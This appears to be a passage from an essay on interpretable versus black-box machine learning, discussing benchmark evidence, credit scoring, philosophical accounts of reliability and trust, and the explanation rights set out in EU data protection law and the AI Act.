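Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models must be harder to interpret, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or income. A recent medical study supports her. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten kinds of model to identify which of 442,067 Americans had ever had a heart attack. They first removed two features that mostly reflect an existing diagnosis, such as a chest scan. They measured how often each model ranked a random person who had had a heart attack above a random person who hadn't. The results ranged only from 0.8395 to 0.8440. The best model was a large pretrained network. One of the others was an explainable boosting machine, a readable model that fits a separate curve for each feature and adds up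 the values, usually with a few terms for pairs of features. It scored 0.8430.

Because they could read the model, Bin Tareaf and colleagues could also see how it used sex. At the chosen cutoff, it detected 89% of men's heart attacks but only 75% of women's. They nearly closed the gap by editing the terms that involved sex and adjusting each group's baseline. Setting separate cutoffs for men and women worked about as well, even for an opaque model. The repair therefore didn't require a readable model, but reading the model did show where the gap came from.

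Other comparisons favour opaque models. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 99 methods on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 tabular datasets. The best method, a pretrained network, won 95% of its comparisons with other methods. Explainable boosting machines won 45%, even when several were averaged together, and linear models won 19%. Opaque models are also improving quickly. The method that led the leaderboard in *TabArena* (2025) now trails the leader by more than 480 rating points, and a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). A study showing that a readable model performs as well as the best black box may therefore soon be out of date.

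The evidence on whether readable models can match black boxes at credit scoring is mixed. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which those that combine many models beat the rest by 3 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. Regulated consumer lenders still mostly use logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability. But Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, found that readable models with only ten features performed about as well as a standard black box on data from the company Lending Club. They chose the ten features using Shapley values from the black box. This is a sensible use of a post-hoc method, because the final model's explanations don't depend on whether those values described the black box correctly.

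A bank also cannot easily tell in advance which readable model will suit its data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes/no predictions like the bank's.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for tasks such as recognising photographs, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into the networks. Ordinary language seems to be another exception, since nobody has a short list of rules that could do what a chatbot does.

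Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain important decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker proposal fits the evidence better, because the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies so much between tasks that someone has to measure it each time. Benchmarks can't settle whether a bank should accept a few more defaults so that it can give every applicant a true reason for its decision.

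### Why simplicity has no single measure

Either law would need a way to decide which models count as readable. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, looks at models that everyone considers easy to understand and finds that we understand different types in different ways. In a linear model, each weight measures how much a feature counts, and a given change in a feature has the same effect whatever the input. A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions and gives one answer for each, so we understand it by following its branches. Räz concludes that one can say clearly what makes a particular type of model interpretable, but that the answer differs between types.

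We can't judge how simple a rule is by counting its parts, because the count depends on the form in which the rule is written, and some forms can't express it at all. The bank that approves anyone with at least ten yeses out of twenty can write its rule in one line, as a sum with a cutoff. A decision tree for the same rule, which asks one question at a time, needs at least 184,756 branches that end in approval, one for each way of giving exactly ten yeses. Another bank approves people who have either a home or a guarantor but not both. A tree can apply this rule with two questions per applicant, but no weighted sum with a single cutoff can express it.

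Räz also notes that every type becomes harder to understand as inputs are added. An explainable boosting machine with 37 features, as in the heart attack study, consists of dozens of curves. A doctor could read the few that matter most for one patient, but probably couldn't hold the whole model in mind.

### Relying on a tested system

Where readable models fall short, people might still have good reason to believe an opaque system's output. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the reliabilist view of justification to computer simulations too long for anyone to survey. Their view, computational reliabilism, holds that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the process that produced it mostly gives true results.

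Durán and Formanek name four indicators that a process is reliable:

- **Verification and validation:** developers check that the program carries out its calculations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers check whether a result survives changes to the model's assumptions.
- **A history of use:** the record should include failures as well as successes.
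- **Expert knowledge:** people who know the subject help to build the system and judge its results.

In 2021 Durán and Karin Jongsma applied this view to medical AI. They argued that doctors can trust a reliable system without being able to see inside it. They also held that a doctor who is justified in believing a result still has to decide whether acting on it is right for the patient.

This is a reasonable account of when to believe a diagnosis. For example, the mammogram classifier's agreement with experts in hospital use is a reason to believe the category it gives to the next image. But a person can't learn from a system's reliability why it made a decision about her. Suppose our bank showed that 95% of the people its network rejected would have defaulted. Vera could conclude that her refusal was probably sound, but she wouldn't know what it depended on, whether she was among the other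 5%, or what she could do about it. Durán and his colleagues needn't disagree, because they only set out to explain when we should believe a system.

Lenders also have trouble measuring reliability. A bank finds out whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. It therefore has the least evidence about the people most likely to ask for an explanation.

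### Trust in opaque science

Inkeri Koskinen argued in 2023 that opaque AI creates a problem for science even when it works well. Scientists can't check everything themselves, so they have to trust one another. Koskinen thinks this trust is reasonable only if someone can take responsibility for each step. If a researcher uses an opaque system to classify a large dataset, nobody can say what criteria it used or whether they were acceptable.

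In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on the scan, describe her training and cite her record, but she can't be sure that nothing else influenced her. If we required full transparency, we couldn't trust any scientist. Peters adds that he doesn't consider reliability enough. He wants developers to work with scientists, monitor their systems, and supply post-hoc explanations that are "sufficiently faithful" to what the system does. He thinks trust comes in degrees, depending on how much uncertainty remains.

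Peters seems right that full transparency is too much to ask. However, his list of ways to check an explanation mixes strong tests with weak ones. Changing a feature and watching the output gives direct evidence of what the output depends on, whereas LIME and SHAP may agree only because both methods make the same mistake.

In his example, the neuroradiologist's colleagues can look at the plaques and judge the diagnosis for themselves. If the plaques are there and support the diagnosis, it hardly matters whether they were what first convinced her. Scientists who want to know whether a conclusion is right can therefore often rely on a good justification, even if it is a false account of how someone reached the conclusion. But a person who wants to know why a bank refused her needs a true account of how the bank decided.

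### Reasons owed to the people affected

Fleisher defends false models as a way of understanding networks, but he thinks a bank must tell applicants what really drove its decisions. He adds that the applicants must be able to understand what it tells them.

On the day a fault made our bank refuse everyone, telling Tomas that he was refused for lack of a steady income could have harmed him, even though the bank would have refused him for that reason on any other day. If he had found a job that morning and already owned his home, the message would have led him to try to fix something that wasn't wrong, and the fault would have gone unreported. The harm is worse if the true reason is illegal. Someone refused because of her race, but told that it was because of her debts, would see no reason to complain to a court.

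A true explanation can give a bad reason, and Fleisher points out that explanations can help us recognise when a decision has no adequate justification. For the applicant whom a network refused through an accident of training, no sufficient reason was shorter than all three hundred of her answers. But the bank could still tell her, briefly and truthfully, that it would have approved her if any one of those answers had been different. She would then see that the refusal was arbitrary.

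### What European law requires

In 2018 Rudin complained that European data protection law didn't make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The right to an explanation is mentioned in the law's preamble, which isn't binding by itself. The binding text gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

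In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit check found the customer's finances inadequate. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A plausible story about how such checks generally work would therefore not be enough.

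The Court also said that a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, wouldn't meet the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. So even if Erasmus and colleagues are right that a full list of weights is an explanation, a bank can't satisfy the law by sending one to Vera. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. "We would have approved you if you had owned a home or had a guarantor" is one such statement, and a bank can check it by running its network again. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the relevant authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

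Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions people make using an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing creditworthiness, when the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention truth or faithfulness, but it is hard to see how a false account of the system's role could be a meaningful explanation.

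The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies Article 86 from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal didn't change the date for Article 86, but it would postpone the section that defines high-risk systems. A delay to that section makes it doubtful whether an applicant like Vera could rely on Article 86 in the meantime, though her rights under data protection law don't depend on it.
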